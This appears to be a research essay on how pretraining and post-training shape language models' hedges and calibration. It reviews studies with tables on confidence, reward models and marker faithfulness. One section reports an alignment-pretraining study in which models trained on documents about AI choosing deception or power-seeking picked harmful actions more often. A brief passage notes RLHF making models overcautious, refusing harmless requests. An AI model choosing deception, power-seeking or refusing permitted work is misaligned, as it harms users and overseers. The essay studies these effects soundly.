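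Whether hedges meet this condition depends on how often hedged claims turn out to be wrong. If other texts confirm hedged claims almost as often as plain ones, a hedge resembles a tag with no reliable meaning, and it shouldn't much affect how strongly a model learns the claim. The chest X-ray readings described earlier are close to this case.

A hedge that predicts nothing can still affect the model's wording, because the model is trained to predict the hedge itself. So ordinary web text may well teach models to reproduce hedges without teaching them to give hedged claims less weight. In the battle example, such a model ends at 0.9 and still hedges.

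### Labels that follow the model's own gaps

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) came closest to comparing well-placed hedges with misplaced ones in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, although they fine-tuned on questions and answers rather than varying the pretraining text. They first had Llama 2 7B answer each trivia question 12 times and counted the wrong answers. They treated questions with many wrong answers as unfamiliar to the model.

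They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the data. The first gave the correct answer to every question. The second replaced the answers to the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The third had the same number of "I don't know" labels, but they were not limited to the unfamiliar questions.

On new questions, the first model gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar, while the second answered "I don't know" more often. The third model's responses did not vary with familiarity. The second and third models were trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but only the second, whose labels matched the gaps in its own knowledge, learned to use that answer informatively. This is good evidence that, at least in fine-tuning, where these labels appear matters more than how many there are.

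Kang and colleagues explain the result with what they call an intelligent blind guess. When a model can't connect a question to anything it knows, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. If $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ the answer that example $i$ supplies, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, the best guess that ignores the question is

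$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i).$$

After ordinary fine-tuning, a model's predictions on unfamiliar questions move toward the mixture of answers that the fine-tuning data gave for unfamiliar questions. In one multiple-choice dataset, the correct letters for familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while the labels for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C.

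If pretraining works similarly, a model asked about an obscure subject will by default follow the wording of the obscure claims in its training text. Where specialists state such facts plainly, the model would plainly state an invented detail, like the made-up lunches in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. Adding thousands of hedges to text about famous disputes would not change that default, because the hedges would have to be attached to the facts that the model fails to learn.

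A fixed corpus can't keep its hedges matched to the facts a model hasn't learned, because that set of facts changes during training. A hedge beside a date that the model can't predict early in pretraining becomes misleading if the model later learns the date. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing a finished base model and then writing labels to suit it, which web authors can't do.

### A target that moves with the model

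Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, made the target change as the model learns. They added a token meaning "I don't know" to the vocabulary and continued pretraining on ordinary text. In the usual loss, the target for each position is a vector $\mathbf{y}$ that puts all its weight on the token that actually follows. They replaced it with

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{y}+\lambda\,\mathbf{u},\qquad \lambda=\frac12\left(1-\frac{p(\text{correct token})}{\max_i p(i)}\right),$$

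where $\mathbf{u}$ puts all its weight on the new token. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and its favorite a probability of 0.4. Then $\lambda$ is 0.375, so the target puts 62.5% of the weight on the correct token and 37.5% on "I don't know". If the correct token is already the model's favorite, $\lambda$ is zero, and an extra penalty discourages the model from using the new token there.

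Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way on a billion tokens of the Pile and tested it on factual sentence completion. As a control, they trained the same model on the same text with the ordinary loss. They also tested the original model with a simple threshold, withholding any answer whose first token had too low a probability. They report precision, the share of attempted answers that are right, and recall, the share of all questions answered correctly. Those two numbers can be used to divide the questions as follows.

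| Test and method | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original model | 52.0% | 48.0% | 0% |
| TriviaQA, same text with ordinary loss | 52.2% | 47.8% | 0% |
| TriviaQA, probability threshold | 41.1% | 17.3% | 41.6% |
| TriviaQA, "I don't know" training | 52.0% | 19.7% | 28.3% |
| PopQA, original model | 35.5% | 64.5% | 0% |
| PopQA, same text with ordinary loss | 35.2% | 64.8% | 0% |
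| PopQA, probability threshold | 20.6% | 11.3% | 68.1% |
| PopQA, "I don't know" training | 20.5% | 5.7% | 73.8% |

On TriviaQA, the new token replaced more than half of the wrong answers with no net loss of right ones. On PopQA, wrong answers nearly disappeared, but the model also lost about four in ten of its right answers.

Much of the necessary information was already in the model. The threshold removed most wrong answers without any training, although it withheld far more right ones on TriviaQA. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning did almost as well there as the new token. The training seems mainly to have taught the model to express uncertainty that researchers could already measure from outside, and a faithful hedge needs that link between the model's uncertainty and its words.

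The control shows that more training on the Pile does not explain the gain. It doesn't show that hedges in the Pile teach nothing, because the control model had no new token to use and the researchers scored only its factual answers. Mistral's original training data also probably included the Pile, so another billion tokens of it may have added little.

A human hedge is a fixed target for the model. If an author wrote "perhaps" beside a date, the model has to predict "perhaps" even after it has learned the date well. If the author was confident, no hedge appears, however often the model gets the date wrong. The new target instead fades as the model learns and appears wherever the model fails, even in text whose author had no doubts.

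The target still reflects more than ignorance of facts. When a phrase has many good continuations, as "Vänern is" does, the model's top prediction will often differ from the word in the text. The loss then pushes the model toward "I don't know" even if it has learned the facts about the lake. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the target may make little sense for some tokens and suggest applying it mainly to factual ones, such as names.

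With a naive version of the loss, the model learned to put most of its probability on the new token everywhere, an extreme form of uniform hedging. The cap of one half in the formula and the penalty for needless use of the token were meant to prevent this. Even with both, the two smallest models (70 and 160 million parameters) became much worse at predicting text.

It is less clear whether the training also affected ordinary words. The tuned Mistral model declined to answer, in words such as "unknown" or "mystery", in 16% of a sample of 200 outputs that lacked the right answer. Cohen and colleagues count these as abstentions but give no comparable figure for the original model, which may also have produced some.

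### Documents that describe how an AI behaves

Training text can also shape a model's behavior by describing AI systems. In a technique called alignment pretraining, developers add documents in which an AI behaves well, hoping the model will behave similarly when someone addresses it as an AI. Researchers have tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they pretrained on 500 billion tokens and then trained on another 50 billion in a stage called midtraining.

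The study compared four models. The first was trained on ordinary data, and the second on data from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The third was trained on ordinary data plus about 400 million tokens of synthetic documents in which an AI takes a harmful option. The fourth was trained on the filtered data plus about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents in which an AI takes the good option. The synthetic text made up only about 1% of midtraining.

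All four models then went through identical post-training, which narrowed the differences between them but did not remove them. In 4,174 short scenarios about matters such as deception and power-seeking, each model chose between two actions, one of them harmful. Without a system prompt (an opening instruction that sets the assistant's role), the model whose training included documents about harmful AI chose the harmful action 60% of the time, the ordinary model 46%, and the model whose training included documents about well-behaved AI 35%. That last figure fell to 24% with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

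The differences also returned after further fine-tuning on multiple-choice and programming questions. The ordinary model and the one trained on harmful examples went back to about the rates they had before post-training, while the one trained on good examples improved slightly further. This suggests that text used late in pretraining can leave a tendency that post-training hides but doesn't remove.

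The effect may be larger partly because the researchers generated the synthetic documents from many of the same scenarios that they later used as questions, with an average of 123 good examples per question. They kept 1,503 questions out of this process to test whether the effect would generalize. They also tried fictional stories about an AI with a special name, which helped less, perhaps because the stories described its behavior less directly. The fourth model differed from the first in both its filtering and its added documents, so comparing only those two doesn't show how much each change contributed.

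These results make it plausible that training on documents about an AI that often hedges would produce a model that often hedges, and this habit could survive post-training. But hedging more often would not be evidence that the model is calibrated. Models A and B in the earlier example hedged equally often, although only A's hedges followed its uncertainty.

The scenarios also differ from hedging because a choice between deceiving a user and being honest has the same right answer for every model, so a document can show an AI choosing honesty. Whether a model should hedge "1843" depends on that model's internal probability for 1843, which no document written in advance can contain. A document can only describe a rule, such as hedging when unsure. To follow that rule, the model would have to connect the word "unsure" with its own uncertainty, and an increase in hedging alone would not show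 that it had.

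## How does post-training change a model's stated certainty?

Most people see a model's hedges only after post-training, which may have added, removed or moved them. To find out how pretraining affected hedging, researchers would have to ask base models how sure they are, which is hard to do.

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested whether a model's confidence keeps up with its knowledge as it learns. They used copies of three open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, saved during pretraining. They left out the most obvious method, asking the model for a probability. They say this generally requires an instruction-tuned model and worked poorly on pretraining copies in their early experiments.

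A base model could fail this test because it has no usable estimate of its own accuracy, or because it has one but doesn't report it when simply asked. The other results favor the second explanation. On TriviaQA, confidence measured by the agreement among a model's possible answers was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 89% of the time. Wang and colleagues then trained small adapters so that the models would state a confidence from 0 to 9, and this stated confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well.

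To test whether the adapters had learned only which questions are hard for every model, the researchers looked at questions that one saved copy answered correctly and another did not. The best adapters gave the right answer the higher confidence in 67% to 69% of these cases, compared with 50% for guessing. So the base models had some information about their own knowledge, and could state it after a little training.

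None of this shows that base models hedge badly. A base model that can't rate its answers numerically might still hedge sensibly when it continues an interview, since web text contains far more hedges than numerical ratings.

### Hedges before and after preference training

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared how models express certainty at different stages of training. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with instructions such as "provide your certainty level", and counted the hedges and boosters in the replies. They tested three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, one fine-tuned on instructions, and one also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also compared LLaMA-2 base models with their chat versions.

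The base models and the instruction-tuned model used more hedges than boosters, while the models trained with RLHF used more boosters than hedges. Zhou and colleagues conclude that RLHF introduced the preference for boosters. The LLaMA-2 comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the fine-tuning before it, so this conclusion depends on a single series of old OpenAI models. There were also exceptions in a larger test of nine deployed models, where the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model and a light version of Claude used more hedges than boosters.

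RLHF can change how much a model hedges by rewarding the kinds of replies people prefer. People compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model on questions about capital cities, using replies with phrases such as "I think it's". They also counted markers in the human preference data used to train that reward model.

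| Wording | Mean reward score | Share of preferred texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | not given | not given |
| Booster | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the people who compared the replies favored plain text over expressions of certainty. They disliked hedges most. Training on these preferences can still produce a model that prefers boosters when a prompt requires some marker, as the prompts in this study did, because raters disliked boosters less than hedges.

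The counts alone don't prove that people dislike hedges. If hedged replies are more often wrong, people who simply prefer right answers will reject hedged replies more often. The reward scores are better evidence, because there the question stayed the same and only the wording changed.

The reward model also seems to have exaggerated the human preference. Under the usual formula for reward models, a reply that scores $d$ points higher should be preferred with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, so the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that people would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the preference data, hedges were only about an eighth more common in rejected texts than in preferred ones. Questions about capital cities may be a special case, since few people want a hedged answer to them. But a reward model could still turn a small human bias into a large one before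 it reaches the language model.

A model can also sound confident merely because it stops hedging. In an experiment with 25 people, Zhou and colleagues showed the opening words of an AI's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants said they would rely on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that opened with boosters. When the opening contained a hedge, they said they would look the answer up about 90% of the time.

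### What happens to internal probabilities

Post-training also changes the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on part of the MMLU exam. The base model's probabilities for the four answer letters closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match much worse. The two versions were about equally accurate on multiple-choice questions in the exams OpenAI used, so the loss of calibration did not come from a loss of knowledge.

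Developers seem to have stopped publishing this comparison. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the reports for nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. They describe their check as an illustration, not a full survey. Current evidence therefore comes mostly from open models, whose base versions anyone can download.

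Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six such pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. The averages on MMLU are below.

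| Version | Accuracy | ECE of answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Most of the increase in calibration error after post-training was present without the chat template, so it comes from the changed weights more than from the conversational format. The increase varied greatly between models. Calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in the largest Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma model.

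The theory described earlier predicts that reinforcement learning can break calibration, but supervised fine-tuning can too, even though it keeps the same kind of loss as pretraining. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on example replies, without any preference training. On a version of MMLU in 42 languages, the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.02 to 0.07, while accuracy rose by only about a percentage point. With one of the fine-tuning datasets, the error of a small Gemma model rose from 0.05 to 0.32.

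Confidence rose even in languages unlikely to appear in the fine-tuning data. In Yoruba, for instance, it rose while accuracy stayed the same. If the data contained no Yoruba, the rise can't have come from learning more Yoruba facts, so fine-tuning must have raised confidence generally. Mistral 7B was an exception on a second benchmark, where it became slightly better calibrated.

The usual fine-tuning target puts all its weight on one token, so it rewards extreme probabilities even when the example reply is only one of many good ones. Huang and colleagues prevented most of the damage to calibration with label smoothing, which moves a small part of each target's weight from the correct token to all the others. At a smoothing rate of 0.1, the small Gemma model's calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.04, and its accuracy barely changed.

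### Stated confidence as a substitute

If post-training distorts a model's probabilities, the confidence it states might be a better guide. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that it often was, in tests of five models trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models answered open questions and stated a probability with each answer. The researchers compared this with the model's internal probability, which they estimated from ten sampled answers because most of the models did not reveal their token probabilities.

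GPT-4's stated confidence had a lower calibration error than its sample agreement on all three question sets, with 0.024 versus 0.078 on TriviaQA, 0.201 versus 0.219 on science questions, and 0.350 versus 0.445 on TruthfulQA. When the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, the error for stated confidence fell to 0.056 on science questions and 0.198 on TruthfulQA. Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than its sample agreement on two of the three sets, and Llama 2's improvement was less consistent than GPT-4's.

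Part of this gain came from stated probabilities being closer, on average, to the model's actual accuracy. Tian and colleagues also measured how useful each kind of confidence would be for choosing which answers to keep. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's single stated probability was slightly less useful for this than sample agreement (0.937 against 0.950), although its calibration error was much lower. On TruthfulQA, the stated probability was better on both measures.

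The same caution applies to the test with words. GPT-4 chose from a list of phrases such as "likely", and the researchers converted each phrase to a number, using either a survey of human readers or the model's accuracy with that phrase on other questions. The second conversion reduced the error on science questions from 0.148 to 0.028. But a model that wrote "likely" every time, like model C in the earlier example, would get a near-perfect score with that conversion too.

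Tian and colleagues tested stated confidence only after post-training, so their results can't show which stage of training produced it. The studies from 2026 include base models, and they don't replicate Tian and colleagues' 2023 result. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The post-trained model's stated confidence was not better calibrated than its answer probabilities in any of the nine combinations, though the two tied in one. Both results may be right, because these models are much smaller than GPT-4, and probabilities for a list of options may measure a model's certainty better than ten sampled answers do.

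### More confident, but not necessarily better informed

The two studies with base models appear to disagree about how post-training affects stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it made calibration much worse, with the average error of stated percentages across their six pairs rising from 0.39 in the base models to 0.61 in the post-trained models with a chat template. But Proskurina and colleagues found that stated confidence became better calibrated in six of their nine combinations.

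The two studies' results differ mostly because of their designs. Proskurina and colleagues asked about the answer the model had chosen, which was right 57% to 85% of the time. Base models often stated less confidence than that, so a rise could bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of four options, only one of which is right. In that design, almost any rise in confidence makes calibration worse unless it falls mainly on the right option.

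Proskurina and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B show that a better ECE may mean little. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and version | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Difference | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, base | 82.2 | 49.2 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| School science, post-trained | 82.2 | 90.4 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| MMLU, base | 64.1 | 48.2 | 15.9 | 16.6 |
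| MMLU, post-trained | 68.4 | 91.8 | 23.4 | 23.7 |
| Common sense, base | 70.8 | 46.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Common sense, post-trained | 75.9 | 91.1 | 15.2 | 15.9 |

The calibration error is almost exactly the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The base model's average confidence was just under 50% on all three benchmarks, and the post-trained model's was just over 90%, although accuracy varied by 14 points or more between benchmarks. A model that always stated 49% confidence before post-training and 90% afterward would have produced nearly the same table. The real models may have varied their confidence from question to question, but these figures don't show that the variation was useful.

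Both the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 stated their lowest average confidence on the common-sense questions, where they were most accurate, and their highest on MMLU, where they were least accurate. Post-training raised the model's stated confidence but did not correct this order.

The base models in the other study were not good at stating confidence either. Since a quarter of the options were right, a model that always said 50% would have had a calibration error of 0.25. Five of the six base models did worse than that with percentages, and all six did worse with a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high".

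Llama 3.1 70B was the exception, with an error of 0.17. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, was 0.14. A model with no information about which option is right would score 0.19 at best on this test, on average, so the base model's percentages carried some information. After post-training, its Brier score with the chat template was 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. Post-training seems to have removed useful information from at least this model's stated confidence, though the result applies to percentages, not hedges.

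### Confidence in the assistant's own words

Kadavath and colleagues noted that a base model has no explicit way to tell its own words from anyone else's. A chat template provides one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this matters by placing the same answer in either the user's message or the assistant's and asking post-trained models how likely it was to be right.

The models were more confident in an answer when it was in the assistant's message than when it was in the user's. The average difference was 18 percentage points for stated percentages, 27 for phrases, and 16 for the probability of "true". The researchers call this an ownership bias. The difference varied a good deal, and was less than two points for Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages. Moving the answer into the user's message also reduced the average calibration error, by 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases.

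Here, a model's "own" answer is one labeled as the model's, whether or not the model would have chosen it. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, and the model would usually not have chosen three of them. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the label, not of having arrived at the answer. Post-training may have taught the models that whatever an assistant says is probably right, since most of the assistant replies they trained on were good.

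This would change the earlier argument about the author a model infers. After a shaky answer, a base model might predict an ill-informed author, who hedges. A post-trained model already has an author, the assistant, whose reputation doesn't depend on the answer just given. An error in the assistant's message would then be less likely to be followed by "but I'm not sure" than the same error on an ordinary web page. This is an inference from confidence ratings, since none of these studies compared hedging in the two contexts.

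### The base model as a reference

The damage post-training does to a model's answer probabilities seems to be repairable. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, corrected a post-trained model's confidence by comparing it with a base model, without using the right answers. They used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by one number, $\tau$, before converting them to probabilities. A $\tau$ above 1 makes the model less confident without changing its first choice.

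If $p(x)$ is the base model's distribution over the options for question $x$, and $g(x)$ is the list of the post-trained model's raw scores, the method chooses

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_{\tau>0}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{A}}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)/\tau)\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the questions on which both models choose the same option. The restriction matters because post-training usually improves accuracy. Suppose the base model gives B a probability of 0.2 and the post-trained model chooses B. The 0.2 belongs to an option that the base model rejected, and it is a poor estimate of how often the better model is right. Luo and colleagues prove that when the base model gives the other model's choice less than an equal share of the probability, the best $\tau$ for that question is infinite, which makes all options equally likely. With such questions included, the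 corrected model became underconfident.

The method reduced Gemma 3 12B's calibration error on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%. Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses the correct answers, reduced it to 9.8%. The method also reduced the error of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%, using the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference.

A single number per subject corrected most of the miscalibration, which suggests that post-training mainly inflated the probabilities. The GPT-4o result also shows that the reference model doesn't need to have the same knowledge as the model being corrected. A base model from another company can hardly reflect what GPT-4o in particular has failed to learn, but it can supply a reasonable overall level of confidence, because many of the same questions are hard for different models. The correction fixes the average confidence, but it doesn't show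 that the model can recognize gaps in its own knowledge.

No such dial exists for hedges. Once post-training has removed "I think" from an answer, rescaling the remaining words won't bring it back.

### Which hedges disappear?

An assistant's hedge rate is therefore a poor measure of what the model learned in pretraining. An assistant that never hedges may come from a base model that hedged faithfully, and one that hedges often may have learned to from human feedback. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also warns that RLHF can make a model overcautious, so that it refuses harmless requests or hedges too much in answering them.

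The hedges and boosters that remain after post-training are somewhat informative about whether an answer is right. In the test of nine deployed models, 53% of answers with boosters were right, compared with 32% of hedged answers. Guessing would get 25% right. About 20% of replies contained boosters and 14% contained hedges, and boosters appeared in 17% of all wrong answers. These figures imply that the models hedged roughly 17% of their wrong answers and 10% of their right ones, so wrong answers were about 1.7 times as likely to be hedged.

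Some of that ratio probably reflects differences between models. Two of the lighter models hedged more than they boosted, and weaker models also get more answers wrong, so pooling all nine would make hedges look informative even if each model hedged at random. More importantly, all nine had already been through post-training, so the 32% can't show whether hedges were more or less informative before it.

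A simple model of RLHF shows what an even removal of hedges would look like. In its standard form, RLHF maximizes reward while penalizing distance from the starting model, with a weight $\beta$. If a hedge costs $\delta$ points of reward whatever the question, the best solution multiplies the odds of hedging by the same factor everywhere:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{hedge}\mid q,t)}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{plain}\mid q,t)}=e^{-\delta/\beta}\;\frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{hedge}\mid q,t)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{plain}\mid q,t)}.$$

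Of the earlier hundred answers, 40 are unsure and right half the time, and 60 are sure and right nine times in ten. In this example, the base model hedges 60% of the unsure answers and 20% of the sure ones, and the factor is 0.1. The last column below shows a different case, in which training rewards hedging about medicine and penalizes it about geography, so the factor is 10 for the 40 medical answers and 0.1 for the 60 geography answers.

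| | Before | Same penalty everywhere | Reward depends on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 36 | 7 | 38 |
| Unsure answers with a hedge, of 40 | 24 | 5 | 28 |
| Hedged answers that are right | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Plain answers that are right | 80% | 75% | 82% |
| Hedged medical answers, of 40 | 19 | 4 | 35 |
| Hedged geography answers, of 60 | 17 | 3 | 3 |

An even penalty leaves each remaining hedge about as informative as before. The accuracy gap between plain and hedged answers stays near 16 points, but 35 of the 40 unsure answers now have no warning, up from 16 before the penalty. Comparing only the accuracy of hedged and plain answers would not reveal this loss.

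When reward depends on topic, a reader can learn little from hedges within either topic, even though the hedge rate hardly changes and the accuracy gap grows to 22 points. Nearly every medical answer now has a hedge and nearly every geography answer lacks one, so hedging has largely become a style rather than a sign of uncertainty. OpenAI's remark about overcautious replies and the penalty on hedged answers about capitals make this case plausible, but neither is a measurement of how hedges relate to uncertainty within a topic.

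Post-training could also keep the informative hedges. People who compare replies may dislike "I think" more before a right answer than before a wrong one, where it at least softens the error. Researchers could test this using preference data on pairs of replies that give the same answer with and without a hedge, checking whether the penalty for hedging is smaller when the answer is wrong. The penalty probably won't be smaller if people can't tell which answers are wrong.

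Even if nobody dislikes hedges, post-training may remove them by raising the model's internal probabilities. Suppose a base model hedges whenever its internal probability for an answer is below 0.7, and post-training raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.95 without making the answer more likely to be right. The model stops hedging on that answer while still following its rule. Its wording is faithful to its new internal probability, so only a comparison with the base model's 0.6 shows that the reader has lost a warning about the answer.

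Comparing a model's hedging before and after post-training therefore requires its internal probabilities at both stages. Researchers could give every version of an open model the same questions inside the same plain text, such as an interview, and measure the probability that the reply contains a hedge. The prompt shouldn't include examples that pair hedges with hard questions, because they would teach the model the pattern being tested. If, among questions on the same topic, the base model hedged more when it gave its answer a lower probability, and the assistant no longer did, post-training would have removed something that pretraining taught. If the base model never showed this pattern, post-training couldn't have removed it.

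## Do current models' hedges follow their internal probabilities?

Assistants usually answer plain factual questions without hedging, however unsure they are. In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini and two GPT models on questions from Natural Questions and PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even on questions where their repeated samples disagreed a good deal. Their faithfulness scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, and a model that never hedges should score about 0.5.

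Asking the models to hedge when unsure helped in a few cases. On PopQA, Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 with this instruction alone, but 0.53 when the prompt also included worked examples. GPT-4 reached 0.63 after similar examples were added. No score on Natural Questions was above 0.59, and even in the best cases the wording was only weakly correlated with internal probability. Later tests also ask for hedges, so they mostly measure how well a model chooses its words when told to express doubt.

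### The accuracy behind each marker

Faithfulness scores depend on how people read a hedge. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by defining a marker's confidence as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers to a quiz and 150 are right, the marker's confidence on that quiz is 0.75. This value is useful only if it stays near 0.75 on other quizzes.

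The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models on seven question sets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. They required one marker per answer. On new questions from the same set, marker confidence predicted accuracy with an average calibration error of 0.08. When the researchers applied the values to a different set, the error rose to 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 for confidence the same models stated as a number.

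Neither figure for the markers is much evidence of whether the hedges carry information. If a model chose its markers at random, each marker's accuracy would equal the model's overall accuracy on that question set. Those values would predict the markers' accuracy almost perfectly on new questions from the same set, but would fail to predict it on a harder set.

Rank order is more informative, because markers chosen at random would have no stable order. Across pairs of question sets, the average rank correlation was 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.37. Rare markers don't explain the low average, which stayed at 0.21 when the researchers kept only markers that occurred at least 100 times.

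Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure that only 4 of 49 combinations of model and question set had a marker with an accuracy below 10%. This seems too strict, because three of the seven sets had yes-or-no questions, on which guessing is right half the time. An accuracy below 10% there would mean that the model identified the right answer and usually gave the other one.

### Letting each model use its own code

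Liu and Cohan replaced accuracy with internal probability, which they estimated from repeated samples. They defined a marker's value, called marker internal confidence, as the average internal probability of the sentences that contain it. They tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families on 11 question sets. They prompted each model for a short hedged answer with at most one marker per sentence. A second model extracted the markers and merged variants such as "possible" and "possibly". They treated the absence of a hedge as its own marker.

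The study uses seven metrics. Two of them measure variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Metric | Range over 13 models | What faithful hedging would give |
|---|---|---|
| Error when a marker's value predicts the internal probability of new sentences, same task | 0.08 to 0.16 | near 0 |
| The same error on a different task | 0.12 to 0.29 | near 0 |
| Variation of one marker's value between tasks | 0.11 to 0.40 | near 0 |
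| Variation between different markers' values within a task | 0.08 to 0.29 | high, if the model's certainty varies |
| Rank correlation of markers between tasks | 0.32 to 0.90 | near 1 |
| Correlation across tasks between marker values and accuracy | 0.07 to 0.70 | no fixed value |
| Correlation across tasks between marker values and faithfulness as people read the hedges | −0.66 to 0.68 | no fixed value |

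Liu and Cohan conclude that models separate their markers poorly, mainly because the values within a task lie close together. They may well be right, but this metric alone can't establish it. Model A, from the earlier example of a hundred answers, hedged perfectly, with an average internal probability of 0.5 for hedged answers and 0.9 for plain ones. Its variation between markers is 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29, which equals the highest value in the study. If probabilities were evenly spread and five markers divided them neatly, the value would be 0.57. Whether a value is low therefore depends on how much a model's certainty varies from question to question. Liu and Cohan note that internal probabilities on each task generally ran from 0 to 1, but the range doesn't show how many answers were near either end.

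The error on the same task has a similar problem. An error of 0.11 is impressive if internal probabilities vary widely, but not if nearly all of them are close to 0.9. A useful baseline would be the error from ignoring the markers and always guessing the task's average, but none of the seven metrics includes it.

### How much of the rank order comes from plain answers

Liu and Cohan first ranked plain sentences together with hedges, and for most of the models the order was similar from task to task. This initial result seemed like good evidence that the markers mean something. They then ranked only the hedges.

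| Model | Error, same task | Error, different task | Rank correlation, all markers | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
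| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Over all 13 models, the median fell from 0.77 to 0.39. A single stable item can raise a rank correlation a lot when the list is short. If a model had $n$ markers, counting the plain sentence as one, and always ranked the plain sentence first but its hedges in random order, the rank correlation would average $3/(n+1)$, which is 0.43 with five hedges and 0.75 with two. Much of the apparent order therefore comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

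The order of a model's phrases by internal probability can also be stable but wrong. A model that consistently used its most confident wording for the answers with the lowest internal probability would get a perfect rank correlation. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had an average internal probability of 0.74, while its sentences with "most likely" averaged 0.81.

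Within the Qwen3 family, larger models had smaller errors and steadier markers, but their markers were also closer together. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors in the study but almost no stable order among its hedges. Both results would follow if better models give the same answer more often, because their internal probabilities would then be high nearly everywhere and any marker would predict them well.

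### "Possibly" on easy and hard questions

Liu and Cohan's results for Qwen3-32B show that a marker can keep its rank and still be useless as a probability. The table gives their values for five of the 11 question sets.

| Question set | "Probably" | "Possibly" |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PopQA (obscure people and works) | 0.66 | 0.50 |
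| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 0.67 | 0.24 |

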